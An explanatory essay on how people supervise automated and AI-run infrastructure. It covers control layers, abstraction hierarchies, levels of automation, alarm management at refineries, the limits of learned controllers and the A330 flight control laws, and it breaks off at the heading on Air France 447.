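# Human oversight of AI-run infrastructure: supervisory control and layers of abstraction

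## Supervisory control, control layers and what oversight requires

In supervisory control, a person gives automatic subsystems goals and limits, watches the results and intervenes when needed. Operators of refineries, power stations, airliners and electricity grids all work this way. A refinery operator enters a temperature and a controller adjusts the fuel valve; a pilot sets an altitude and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. These operators are responsible for equipment they rarely touch and see mostly through computer-generated displays.

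The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) set out in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been working on the idea since the 1960s. In the analogy, a supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the detailed results for the supervisor. Automatic subsystems can take the staff's place. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by itself, measuring, acting and measuring again without waiting for the person. A looser sense also includes computers that only process data for a display or expand one command into many small steps. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may not be able to tell which kind is at work, because both involve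 seeing and acting through the computer.

How well the arrangement protects people and equipment depends on what the supervisor can learn through that computer, what they can change, and how much time they have to do it.

### The supervisor's five tasks

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five tasks: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. A remote manipulator arm that his MIT laboratory built in the late 1970s, with undersea work in mind, illustrates them on a small scale. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator first planned the steps. The operator then taught the arm by placing the gripper on the nut, pressing a button to record the position, setting a gripping force and recording a half turn. They also added a rule that the arm should pull and, if the resistance exceeded a limit, go back and turn again because the nut was still on. The operator monitored the arm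 as it ran the routine, and could intervene by pulling on the control stick, which returned the arm to manual control at once. If the routine failed, the operator learned from it and wrote a better one.

The tasks run at different speeds. Sheridan and Hennessy, who call teaching "instructing", draw them as a cycle with three feedback loops. In the first, a person alternates between monitoring and making small adjustments to a target, with little or no delay. In the second, an intervention leads to new instructions after a moderate delay. In the third, experience improves plans only after a long delay. An undated essay by Sheridan, in *Automation*, adds a task, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. This is useful because a person who has noticed a fault still has to understand it, which leaves less time to act.

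Computers can do part of any of these tasks. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a nuclear plant in which electronics trigger the emergency safeguards (inserting the boron rods, injecting high-pressure coolant) when conditions become extreme, while people take the follow-up actions and handle the less threatening failures entirely themselves. The prevailing belief in 1984 was that human supervisors handled non-routine circumstances far better than any computer, partly because nobody could write down the equations or criteria for them. So computers did the routine work and left the rest to people. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the drawbacks of this division a year earlier in "Ironies of Automation".

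### A water tank and its control layers

Imagine a tank that supplies cooling water to a plant. A pump fills it through a valve, and the plant draws water from the bottom. The tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and walls 4 metres high, and the operators want the water 3 metres deep.

The valve is at the bottom of the stack. It has a motor, and it takes a command between 0 and 100 percent open. That command comes from a control loop, made up of a level sensor, a small controller and the valve itself. Every second the controller subtracts the measured level *h* from the setpoint *r*, the target value it has to hold, and computes the valve opening *u* from the error *e* = *r* − *h*:

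*u* = *K*ₚ × *e* + *K*ᵢ × (the error accumulated over time)

An engineer chooses the two constants. *K*ₚ sets how far the valve opens per metre of shortfall, and *K*ᵢ sets how quickly the opening grows while a shortfall lasts. The setpoint of 3 metres comes from a supervisory computer, which manages this loop and perhaps forty others, records their readings, raises alarms and draws the screen the operator watches. The production schedule is the level above the supervisory computer, and it may require a fuller tank by Wednesday night if the plant is to run at full output on Thursday. Each of these levels is a control layer, which takes targets from the layer above and reports a summary back to it.

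The interlock is an automatic device that works independently of all of them. Here it is a float switch at 3.8 metres, wired directly to the pump's power supply. When the water lifts the float, the pump stops, regardless of the valve position, the supervisory computer's commands or the schedule. The switch takes no setpoint, and operators cannot adjust it from the screen.

Engineers usually draw the layers as the Purdue model, a diagram that grew out of work at Purdue University around 1990. Level 0 is the physical equipment, level 1 the sensors and basic controllers, level 2 the supervisory computers and operator screens, level 3 site-wide production management, and level 4 business planning. The tank's valve is at level 0, its control loop at level 1 and its supervisory computer at level 2. The schedule is at level 3 or 4, depending on who writes it. Engineers usually draw safety devices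 such as the interlock in a separate box beside the lowest levels.

Layering saves attention, because nobody could watch forty valves, but it can also conceal trouble. Suppose a pipe joint at the foot of the tank starts to leak. The level dips by a few millimetres, the loop opens the valve a little wider, and the level returns to 3.00 metres. Over several days the leak grows and the valve goes from 40 percent open to 95, while the screen still shows the tank on target. The supervisory layer shows no sign of trouble until the valve is fully open and can no longer make up for the leak. If the tank is then losing a net 10 litres a second, the level falls by a millimetre a second and the tank is empty in 50 minutes. If the screen had also shown the valve opening, the operator would have had days of warning.

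Sheridan and Hennessy write that activity at other levels of such a hierarchy is loosely coupled to any one level and therefore obscured from it. This separation is efficient in normal operation, but in abnormal operation it can make it very hard for the supervisor to work out the system's state. They also conjecture, without testing it, that the chance of losing control through a wrong action grows with the number of levels a command has to cross and with the time it takes to show an effect, unless the lower levels interpret the command sensibly on the spot.

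### Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy

Abstraction in the stack of controllers means leaving out detail, so the supervisory computer handles a level reading and a setpoint and ignores the motor current in the valve. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, used the word differently. His abstraction hierarchy describes one system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts, with each level explaining the one below. It carries no commands, but helps a person work out what the parts are for or why the whole system has stopped working.

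Surfing Complexity's *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (2022), a blog post, lists the five levels. For the tank they could read as follows.

| Level | The water tank |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Keep the plant supplied with cooling water and do not flood the building |
| Abstract function | The water balance: inflow minus outflow equals the change in stored water |
| General function | Pumping, storing, regulating the level |
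| Physical function | What this pump and this valve can do, such as delivering 30 litres a second at full opening |
| Physical form | A steel tank in the yard, a pump in the basement, a corroded joint under the tank |

Rasmussen called this a means-ends hierarchy, with the ends at the top and the means at the bottom. According to Surfing Complexity, people describe a system's proper function from the top down and explain a fault from the bottom up. In the case of the leak, the search starts at the top, where the purpose is under threat. More water passes the valve than the plant receives, so the water balance does not close and the storing function must be losing water somewhere. Somebody then walks out to look at the joint. The explanation runs back up, from the corroded joint to the shortage of cooling water. *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams* (2006) extends the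 scheme from individual operators to two teams that run energy distribution. It keeps the same two directions, down to find the cause of a malfunction and up to find the purpose of a part. Drawing on Rasmussen's work, Sheridan and Hennessy say that the reason for a decision lies one level up and the resources for carrying it out lie one level down.

Every control layer in a plant can work properly, and its operators can still lack such a map. A display of the water balance would have revealed the leak on its first day, when every loop was still holding its setpoint.

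*Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* uses power-plant cases to argue that the scheme has methodological and conceptual problems, including vagueness about what the levels mean and how they relate. The tank example is ambiguous too, since the table lists "regulating the level" as a general function, but a control engineer could fairly call it a physical function of the valve and its controller. This ambiguity does little harm to an operator looking for a leak, but it matters more to a designer who has to decide what goes on which screen.

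### How much of the work to automate

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separate four functions that a machine may perform: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. For the tank, the sensor measures the level, a trend calculation predicts when the tank will run dry, a rule picks a new setpoint and the motor moves the valve. A designer can automate any of the four functions and leave the others to people. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human work rather than simply removing it, and can add new demands for coordination.

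To decide how much to automate, engineers have long used a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). In its familiar wording, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion once the person approves. At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without consulting the person. At level 7 it always reports something about the action afterwards, at level 8 it does so on request, and at level 9 it reports only what the program selects. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. A supervisory computer that displays "setpoint rises to 3.4 metres in 60 seconds unless cancelled" is working at level 6.

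The scale ranks authority but does not record whether the operator with the 60-second veto understands why 3.4 metres might be wrong. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, trace this omission to a simplified reading of the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, which the US Air Force strategist John Boyd devised to describe decision-making in combat. Level scales concentrate on deciding and acting. In Boyd's original, they say, most of the difficulty lay in orienting, or making sense of what one has observed, and the familiar failures of human supervision are largely failures to orient.

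The evidence for the scales is also questionable. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning, who study process control in realistic simulators, re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects performance, workload and awareness. Only four of the 18 had used participants other than students. In those four and their own experiment on licensed nuclear operators, they found little sign that the degree of automation predicted these outcomes. In their own experiment, the operators' awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, although the laboratory studies suggested it would fall. Five studies, one of them unpublished at the time, are limited support for a general claim, but they are the ones that most resemble work in a control room.

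Practitioners also had reasons to doubt the levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US government working group which found that several airlines had written rigid levels into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other features on and off in combinations that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody did.

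In the four-function model's defence, it never treated the level of automation as the whole answer. In *Designing automation for human use* (2010), the primary test for choosing a level is its effect on people, including their mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. But the designer still has to find out what those effects are, and the level number does not help much with that. A more direct design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires meaningful tasks for users at any level of automation, on the ground that people cannot stay aware of a system's state passively.

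### Learned controllers

A learned controller chooses actions using a rule that came from data or from trial and error, rather than being written by an engineer. The usual trial-and-error method is reinforcement learning, which the tank example can illustrate in outline.

Every minute the program receives a description of the state: the water level, how fast it is changing, the plant's demand and the price of electricity. It returns an action, say a valve opening. An engineer has written a reward, a score for each minute, such as

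reward = −(*h* − 3)² − *c* × (energy used)

where *h* is again the level in metres and *c* fixes how much a unit of energy counts against a deviation from 3 metres. The rule that turns states into actions, which specialists call the policy, is commonly a neural network: a long chain of multiplications and additions whose coefficients, the weights, start out random. Training then runs the tank many thousands of times, as a rule in simulation. The program tries actions with some randomness and adds up the rewards that follow, counting later ones slightly less. It then shifts the weights so that actions with better-than-expected totals become more likely in similar states. When the scores stop improving, engineers will often freeze the weights and connect the policy to the plant.

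The hand-written loop had two constants, and an operator can learn in a minute what each one does. A small network with four inputs, two inner layers of 64 units and one output has 4,545 weights. Anyone with access can print them all and reproduce the arithmetic that turned the readings at 14:10 into a valve opening of 31 percent, but the arithmetic does not explain why the policy chose that opening. If the network has learned regularities such as "stay below the brim" or "power is cheap at night", they are spread over thousands of weights that also affect every other output. The operator therefore cannot tell from the weights whether the valve closed because demand fell or because the price rose, or what would happen if both changed at once. To find out, somebody has to feed the policy altered readings and observe its output. In Rasmussen's terms, the reward describes the purpose and the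 weights describe the physical form, but nothing describes the levels in between, where an operator would look for an explanation.

Training leaves other gaps. The reward above contains no term for wear, so a policy that swings the valve back and forth every minute can score very well. Training also does not guarantee sensible behaviour in states it did not cover, such as a tank with a leak. Software that generates explanations of a model's outputs is of limited help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies on such tools and concludes that explanations and transparency do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention.

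Supervision is still possible despite all this. An operator may know just as little about what happens inside a conventional controller, and can still read an independent level gauge and switch off the pump. The question is how much an overseer has to know, and what else they need.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers, treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. It holds that a person oversees effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

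An overseer has causal power if they can change what the system does, or its effects, in time to prevent harm. Someone who can only observe the system lacks this power. So does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or actions that the organisation disregards by default. The power needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem.

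Epistemic access means that the overseer can learn what matters about the situation in time to act on it. Sterz and colleagues include knowledge of the system's state, the possible risks, the available interventions and their likely results. They require only that the overseer know enough to recognise the danger and pick an action that reduces it. By this standard, an operator who has a trustworthy gauge and knows that closing the valve is safe does not need to know the 4,545 weights. The weights matter more when the right action depends on what the controller will do next.

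The overseer also needs self-control, the ability to settle on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion destroys this ability, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles during a shift so dull that no normal person could stay focused. If that person's attention lapses, the design of the job is more to blame than their character.

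The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. Malice can prevent this, but conflicting duties are probably a more common cause of failure. For example, an operator may be supposed to shut the plant down when in doubt but have a bonus that depends on production. Accountability can help, because having to explain their decisions makes people attentive, but it can also hurt, because an operator who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand.

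Several influences weaken more than one condition at once. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automatic system's output without enough checking, reduces both the overseer's knowledge and their attention. It grows with the system's reliability. When a controller has been right for months, it is rational for the overseer to turn to other work, and Sterz and colleagues adopt the term "learned carelessness" for the result. Time pressure can remove epistemic access, because the overseer has no time to find out what a warning means. In extreme cases it also removes causal power, because the chance to override passes before the overseer can act.

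On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an operator who could not have known or could not have acted is not morally responsible for the accident, regardless of the job description. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a legal test. Their definitions use words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", and they defend the vagueness by arguing that a factory and an admissions office need different things. But a designer therefore cannot use the conditions alone to determine whether 50 minutes is enough, because that depends on the particular plant.

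### Oversight at different speeds, and its difference from control

Some oversight takes place outside the control room. In a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar, Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They divide it into layers by what people watch and how fast they act. In real-time oversight, people watch the task as it happens and halt or override single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, they review results accumulated over days or weeks and intervene by retraining the system, redesigning it or changing the work around it. The framework also includes compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. In the tank example, the operator who closes the valve by hand is exercising real-time oversight, and the engineer who reviews a month of valve positions and notices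 the creep is exercising systemic oversight.

Real-time and systemic oversight need different information. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cue is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. In the leak, the cue was unavailable in the control room because the screen did not show the valve opening, but it was in the records all along. Real-time overseers can pass a suspicion they cannot resolve to the systemic layer. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting AI agents, which would leave much of the oversight to the slower layers. Their evidence is modest. They filled in a planning template for four fields, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery, and found it useful for exposing unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether it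 prevented harm.

Manheim and Homewood draw the distinction differently. For them, control is operational and aims to prevent failures before or during operation. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of policy and governance, where it detects failures, repairs them and creates incentives to avoid the next one. The interlock on the tank is control under this definition, and so is the operator's use of the valve, which Gaube and colleagues would count as real-time oversight. A review of last month's records is oversight under both definitions. The distinction partly depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood show that an automated production line with a human quality inspector can be seen as a machine under oversight or as a single system with a person inside its control loop.

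The distinction between oversight and control still matters in practice, because oversight meant to prevent harm needs some means of control. An alarm cannot prevent harm if the operator it alerts has no valve to close. Manheim and Homewood object to laws and standards that call for "human oversight" without saying whether they mean oversight or control. The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They also warn about the "human in the loop" whose job is to approve decisions the computer has already made. This arrangement gives the appearance of oversight to a process that is effectively automatic.

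Some processes run too fast for anyone to supervise. Manheim and Homewood give the example of automated fuel injector pumps, for which engineers have to define limits beforehand and enforce them in the program. The designer of a learned controller can do the same. Operating limits can restrict the tank's policy to, for example, valve openings between 20 and 80 percent. A runtime monitor, a program that checks the controller's inputs, outputs or effects during operation, can watch for a level outside the expected band and switch to a fallback controller, here the old loop with its two constants. These safeguards depend on somebody having foreseen the conditions that matter. Manheim and Homewood cite a basic result of control theory, that controlling a system requires knowing it and getting sufficient feedback from it. They conclude that nobody can design such limits in advance where the context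 shifts or the scope of action has no bounds.

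## The refinery control room: alarms and displays

On Sunday 24 July 1994 a severe electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and about five hours later part of the plant exploded. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, traces the direct cause to failures of management, equipment and control systems during those five hours, while the operators were dealing with the disturbance.

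Lightning had started a fire at the crude distillation unit, which supplied the neighbouring cracking plant, and the crude unit shut down. During the morning the operators also shut down every unit of the cracking plant except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. There, a control valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Flammable liquid kept flowing into the vessel but could not leave by its normal route. Once the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, the tall burner that disposes of unwanted gas.

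A knock-out drum stands in front of the flare to catch liquid before it reaches the flame. So much liquid arrived that it passed through the drum into the outlet pipe, which failed. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, ignited some 110 metres away and exploded. The explosion disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, and they lasted until Tuesday evening.

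According to HSE's full investigation report, published in 1997, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The screens did not help them sort the alarms, because the graphics gave no overview of the process. A display comparing the flow into and out of the vessel would probably have revealed the shut valve, regardless of the position the control system showed.

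The operators had hours to act and the means to shut the unit down. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they had causal power but lacked epistemic access. The displays were only part of the cause. HSE also found poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

The 1997 report recommended that displays give an overview of the process, including mass and volume balances where appropriate, and that operators be able to work out such balances themselves. It also recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor, making safety-critical alarms easy to distinguish, and never letting the plant's ultimate safety depend on someone's response to an alarm. In its summary of the accident, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) adds that each alarm should have a documented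 response.

A similar case to Milford Haven occurred in Australia, where explosions at a gas plant on 25 September 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to HPOG, an oil and gas industry group concerned with human performance, operators at the plant routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 a day, and 8,500 during one incident.

### Deciding what deserves an alarm

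Plants end up with too many alarms through a series of sensible decisions, as one person after another realises that something could go wrong and adds an alarm for it. According to *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), the number of alarms in bad conditions eventually becomes a cause of failures itself. EEMUA first published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, is from 2024.

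The remedy starts with an "alarm philosophy", a document that sets out the site's principles for alarms. Engineers then review the potential alarms, select those that meet the principles and record why, a process called rationalisation. The basic test is whether the operator has something useful to do and enough time to do it.

An alarm that the water tank is at 2.5 metres and falling passes the test because the operator can start a spare pump or send someone to look for a leak. If the tank is losing a net 10 litres a second, they have about 42 minutes before it is empty. A message that the pump has started as planned needs no response, so it belongs in the log.

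An alarm's priority should depend on how bad the consequence is and how little time the operator has to prevent it. If the tank drained ten times faster, the operator would have about four minutes, and the same alarm should have a higher priority. But a high priority is useful only if it is rare. Hills compared two companies' alarm records with industry standards and found that the companies assigned high priority five to six times as often as the standards allow. When so many alarms are marked high priority, operators have to work out under pressure which ones to handle first.

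Suppression removes alarms that are justified in general but useless at the moment. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, a practitioners' page, lists the usual methods. Software can silence a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm above it has gone off. It can also silence alarms that come from out-of-service equipment or mean nothing in a particular operating mode. Operators can shelve a nuisance alarm, which sets it aside temporarily. These methods are risky if nobody restores the alarm. For example, an operator who shelves the tank's low-level alarm during maintenance and forgets it no longer has that warning.

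EEMUA 191 recommends that an operator receive no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. In the definitions IChemE uses, an alarm flood is a rate greater than an operator can manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and it ends when the rate drops below five. In the last minutes at Milford Haven, the alarm rate was equivalent to 250 per ten minutes, or 125 for each operator if they shared the alarms equally.

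According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting the target can require a tenfold cut in the number of alarms, which companies struggle to make without reducing operators' awareness of the plant.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* credits a "low integrity" safety alarm with cutting risk by a factor of up to 10, assuming the operator responds correctly. Such an alarm therefore prevents at best nine accidents in ten, which is a good reason to keep the float switch on the tank as well.

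### Petromidia's alarm totals

In July 2026 the software supplier Emerson reported a much larger cut at Petromidia, Romania's largest refinery. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* gives the supplier's figures of more than 2 million alarms a month before the project and fewer than 50,000 after it. Engineers used the software to find alarms that went off most often, stayed on during normal operation, or flickered on and off. They checked proposed changes to alarm limits, priorities and suppression against plant data.

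A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so the totals imply the following averages.

| | Alarms a month | Alarms per ten minutes, whole plant |
|---|---|---|
| Before | more than 2,000,000 | about 463 |
| After | fewer than 50,000 | about 11.6 |

These figures are plant-wide averages from a supplier's account, but the EEMUA target applies to each operator. Emerson says that the refinery now meets the guideline. At 50,000 alarms a month, that would take about twelve operators with equal shares, which is possible at a large refinery, but the report does not give the number of operators. Averages also hide alarm floods, as Emerson warns in an article on alarm statistics, so a month with a low average can still include an hour with far too many alarms.

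The refinery now also keeps its alarm and event history for nearly two months, up from four or five days. Five days of records were too few for an engineer to find a slow change, such as the creeping valve on the leaking tank.

Operators at Petromidia used to adjust temperatures, pressures and flows themselves. Now they set targets for product quality, and control software works out the best unit settings every minute. The parent company, KMG International, credits the software with more than $2.5 million in benefits and savings in 2025. The software also adds a control layer, and operators who no longer make the adjustments may lose the ability to make them well.

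### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used process plants as her main example of what happens when a designer considers operators unreliable and tries to eliminate them. The designer automates every task they can work out how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often the hardest ones, and little support for doing them. Most of these tasks involve watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

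Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setpoint smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so the operator needs more skill than operators did under manual control.

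People also remember knowledge better when they use it, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

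If operators only watched, with an expert on call, the expert would be out of practice too. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

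The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. If the computer takes more factors into account, faster and more precisely, nobody can check its decisions in real time, and the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail.

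Her remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. Failures within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with thoroughly practised responses. She suggests letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't feasible, giving them time on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should teach general strategies. The most reliable plants, where operators hardly ever intervene, may therefore need to spend the most on training them.

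The paper is only a few pages long and is mostly argument, supported by some laboratory results. It does not measure how often automation degrades operators, and in an experiment by Jamieson and Skraaning, nuclear operators' awareness rose with automation, so the decline may not be inevitable. The point about checking is harder to dismiss because it rests on the company's reason for installing the computer.

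*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to human factors specialists. It claims that training, procedures, design and automation all tend to treat human variability as a liability, yet few of them would work without people who adapt. Bainbridge had made a similar point, that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

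### Putting the balances on the screen

Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting for its effects, as the tank's control loop did with the leak. To detect the leak, the operator needed to see how several measurements related to each other. More alarms on the water level would not have helped, since the level was normal.

Most control rooms did not show such relationships. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, describe the usual approach as one indicator for every sensor, which leaves the operator to combine the raw readings mentally. They compare this to tying a shoelace by typing commands to two robot arms while reading the positions of the laces, arms and shoe off 15 separate dials, where even a broken lace would be hard to notice.

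Their alternative, ecological interface design, has two aims. It should let operators see the important properties of the plant directly, using the ordinary human talent for perceiving shapes and changes, and it should support slower reasoning when seeing is not enough. The designer builds an abstraction hierarchy of the plant and puts its levels on the screen, including the physical laws in the middle. For the tank, the relevant law is the balance of mass:

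inflow − outflow = floor area × rate of change of the level

Suppose the plant draws 12 litres a second and the valve, at 40 percent open, supplies the same amount. On the first day of the leak, the joint loses 1 litre a second. The valve now supplies 13, the plant still receives 12, and the level stays at 3.00 metres. With a flow meter on each pipe, the screen can draw the two flows as bars, one above the other, and join their ends with a line. The line is vertical when the flows match. If it slopes while the level holds steady, the operator can see that water is going somewhere else without having to subtract one flow from the other.

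A heated tank also has an energy balance:

heater power + heat carried in − heat carried out = rate of change of stored heat

A mass balance can reveal faults that nobody foresaw. It will show a leak from any joint if the meters are accurate enough, whereas an alarm works only if someone has thought of the problem and chosen a limit. A mass balance cannot reveal a problem that has not yet disturbed the flows, such as a pipe that is corroding but not yet leaking.

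### Tests with students and professional operators

Researchers have tested the idea for years on a simulated plant called DURESS, which has two water reservoirs, two pumps, two heaters and eight valves. The operator must keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting a demand for water from each. In *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente asked whether balance displays help people adapt when the plant changes. Earlier studies had mostly compared performance during faults, which could show that one display was better but not that it made people more adaptable.

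In the first experiment, 16 engineering students each spent about 25 hours on the simulator over 80 trials. Eight had a conventional diagram of pipes and components. The other eight had the same physical information plus graphics of the higher-level functions, including the balances. In each trial, the students had to start the plant and hold all four targets for five minutes. In the last 20 trials, the experimenters changed how fast the components responded, from ten times faster than normal to ten times slower.

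The changes increased average completion times by 24 percent with the balance graphics and 43 percent without them, a statistically significant difference. The graphics helped the students steady a plant that had become unfamiliar, but not get it close to the targets sooner. The time taken to first reach the targets roughly doubled in both groups, with no real difference between them. The time the plant then spent swinging around the targets before settling rose by 58 percent with the graphics and 112 percent without.

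In two experiments, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente found that people generally adapted less well without the functional information, or without graphics that made it visible at a glance, though a minority managed by reasoning it out.

A study with eight students per group on a simplified plant is weak evidence about refineries. *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) tested conditions much closer to the real job. Professional operators used an industrial petrochemical simulator to detect, diagnose and respond to several kinds of process event. One group used their current displays, a second used an ecological display based only on an analysis of the plant, and a third used an ecological display that also drew on an analysis of the operators' tasks.

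Operators finished faster and with fewer control actions using either ecological display than using the current one. But Jamieson reports better fault diagnosis and higher performance scores only for the display that included the task analysis. This exception is important because the balances ought to help most with diagnosis. Apparently operators also need a display that fits their work.

Burns, Jamieson and colleagues tested ecological displays with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator and found that the displays' benefit also depended on the situation. They had an advantage in scenarios beyond those the plant was designed for, where operators could not rely on procedures, but not in scenarios that procedures covered. This roughly fits the displays' purpose of helping with unexpected events, but it makes the investment harder to justify for routine operation.

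Industry may have been slow to adopt the idea. *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* reports visits to three refineries with different control systems. None of the displays helped operators make decisions; they supplied data that the operators had to put together themselves.

### When the controller is learned

Ecological interface design requires engineers to have a physical model of the plant. They must know which quantities balance, where material and energy enter and leave, and which sensors can measure the flows. Refineries and power stations meet this condition fairly well, because water, hydrocarbons and heat follow known laws and travel through documented pipes.

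Operators can still use these displays to find and respond to faults when the controller is a neural network. If a network replaced the tank's hand-written control loop, the same display would still reveal the leak, and the operator could send someone to the joint or take over by hand without knowing why the network had opened the valve.

Operators could not tell from the balance what the policy would do next. Bainbridge argued that if a person has to check a computer's individual decisions, the computer should use methods, criteria and a pace that the person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Neural networks usually don't meet this requirement.

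## The airline flight deck: Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The operators at Milford Haven had about five hours to find the shut valve. Pilots who take over from an autopilot may have a few minutes, and they have to fly by hand while they look for the fault. There are several computers between the pilots and the surfaces that steer the aircraft, and the rules those computers follow can change during an emergency.

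### From the side-stick to the control surfaces

The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes the control layers on an Airbus A330. The flight management system, at the top, handles the route and calculates figures such as the highest recommended altitude. One layer down, the autopilot steers the aircraft and the autothrust sets the engine power. The same computers drive the flight director, a pair of bars on each pilot's main display that show which way the autopilot would steer. A pilot flying by hand can follow the bars.

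The flight control computers are the next layer. They receive electrical signals from the pilot's side-stick and calculate where each control surface should go, so a pilot who has switched off the autopilot is still giving targets to a computer.

One job of these computers is to prevent a stall. A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls: the airflow breaks away from it and much of the lift disappears. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

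Engineers call the rules that turn stick movements into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces "control laws". The A330 has a normal law and several degraded ones for use after failures. In most of them, the pilot pulls or pushes the stick to command a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight that people on board feel as g.

| Control law | Stick forward or back | Stick sideways | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
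| Normal | Requests a load factor | Requests a rate of roll | The computers keep the angle of attack below the stall, even with the stick fully back |
| Alternate 1 | Requests a load factor | Requests a rate of roll | Warning only |
| Alternate 2 | Requests a load factor | Moves the surfaces directly | Warning only |
| Direct | Moves the surfaces directly | Moves the surfaces directly | Warning only |

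The normal law needs a reliable airspeed. Three independent systems measure it, each with its own Pitot probe, a forward-facing tube that senses the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight control computers use the middle value of the three. If one value differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree too much, the computers reject them as well and change to alternate 2. They also change to alternate 2 if the value they are using drops by more than 30 knots within one second.

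This scheme handles a single bad probe well but is much less useful when ice blocks all three at about the same time.

### Air France 447

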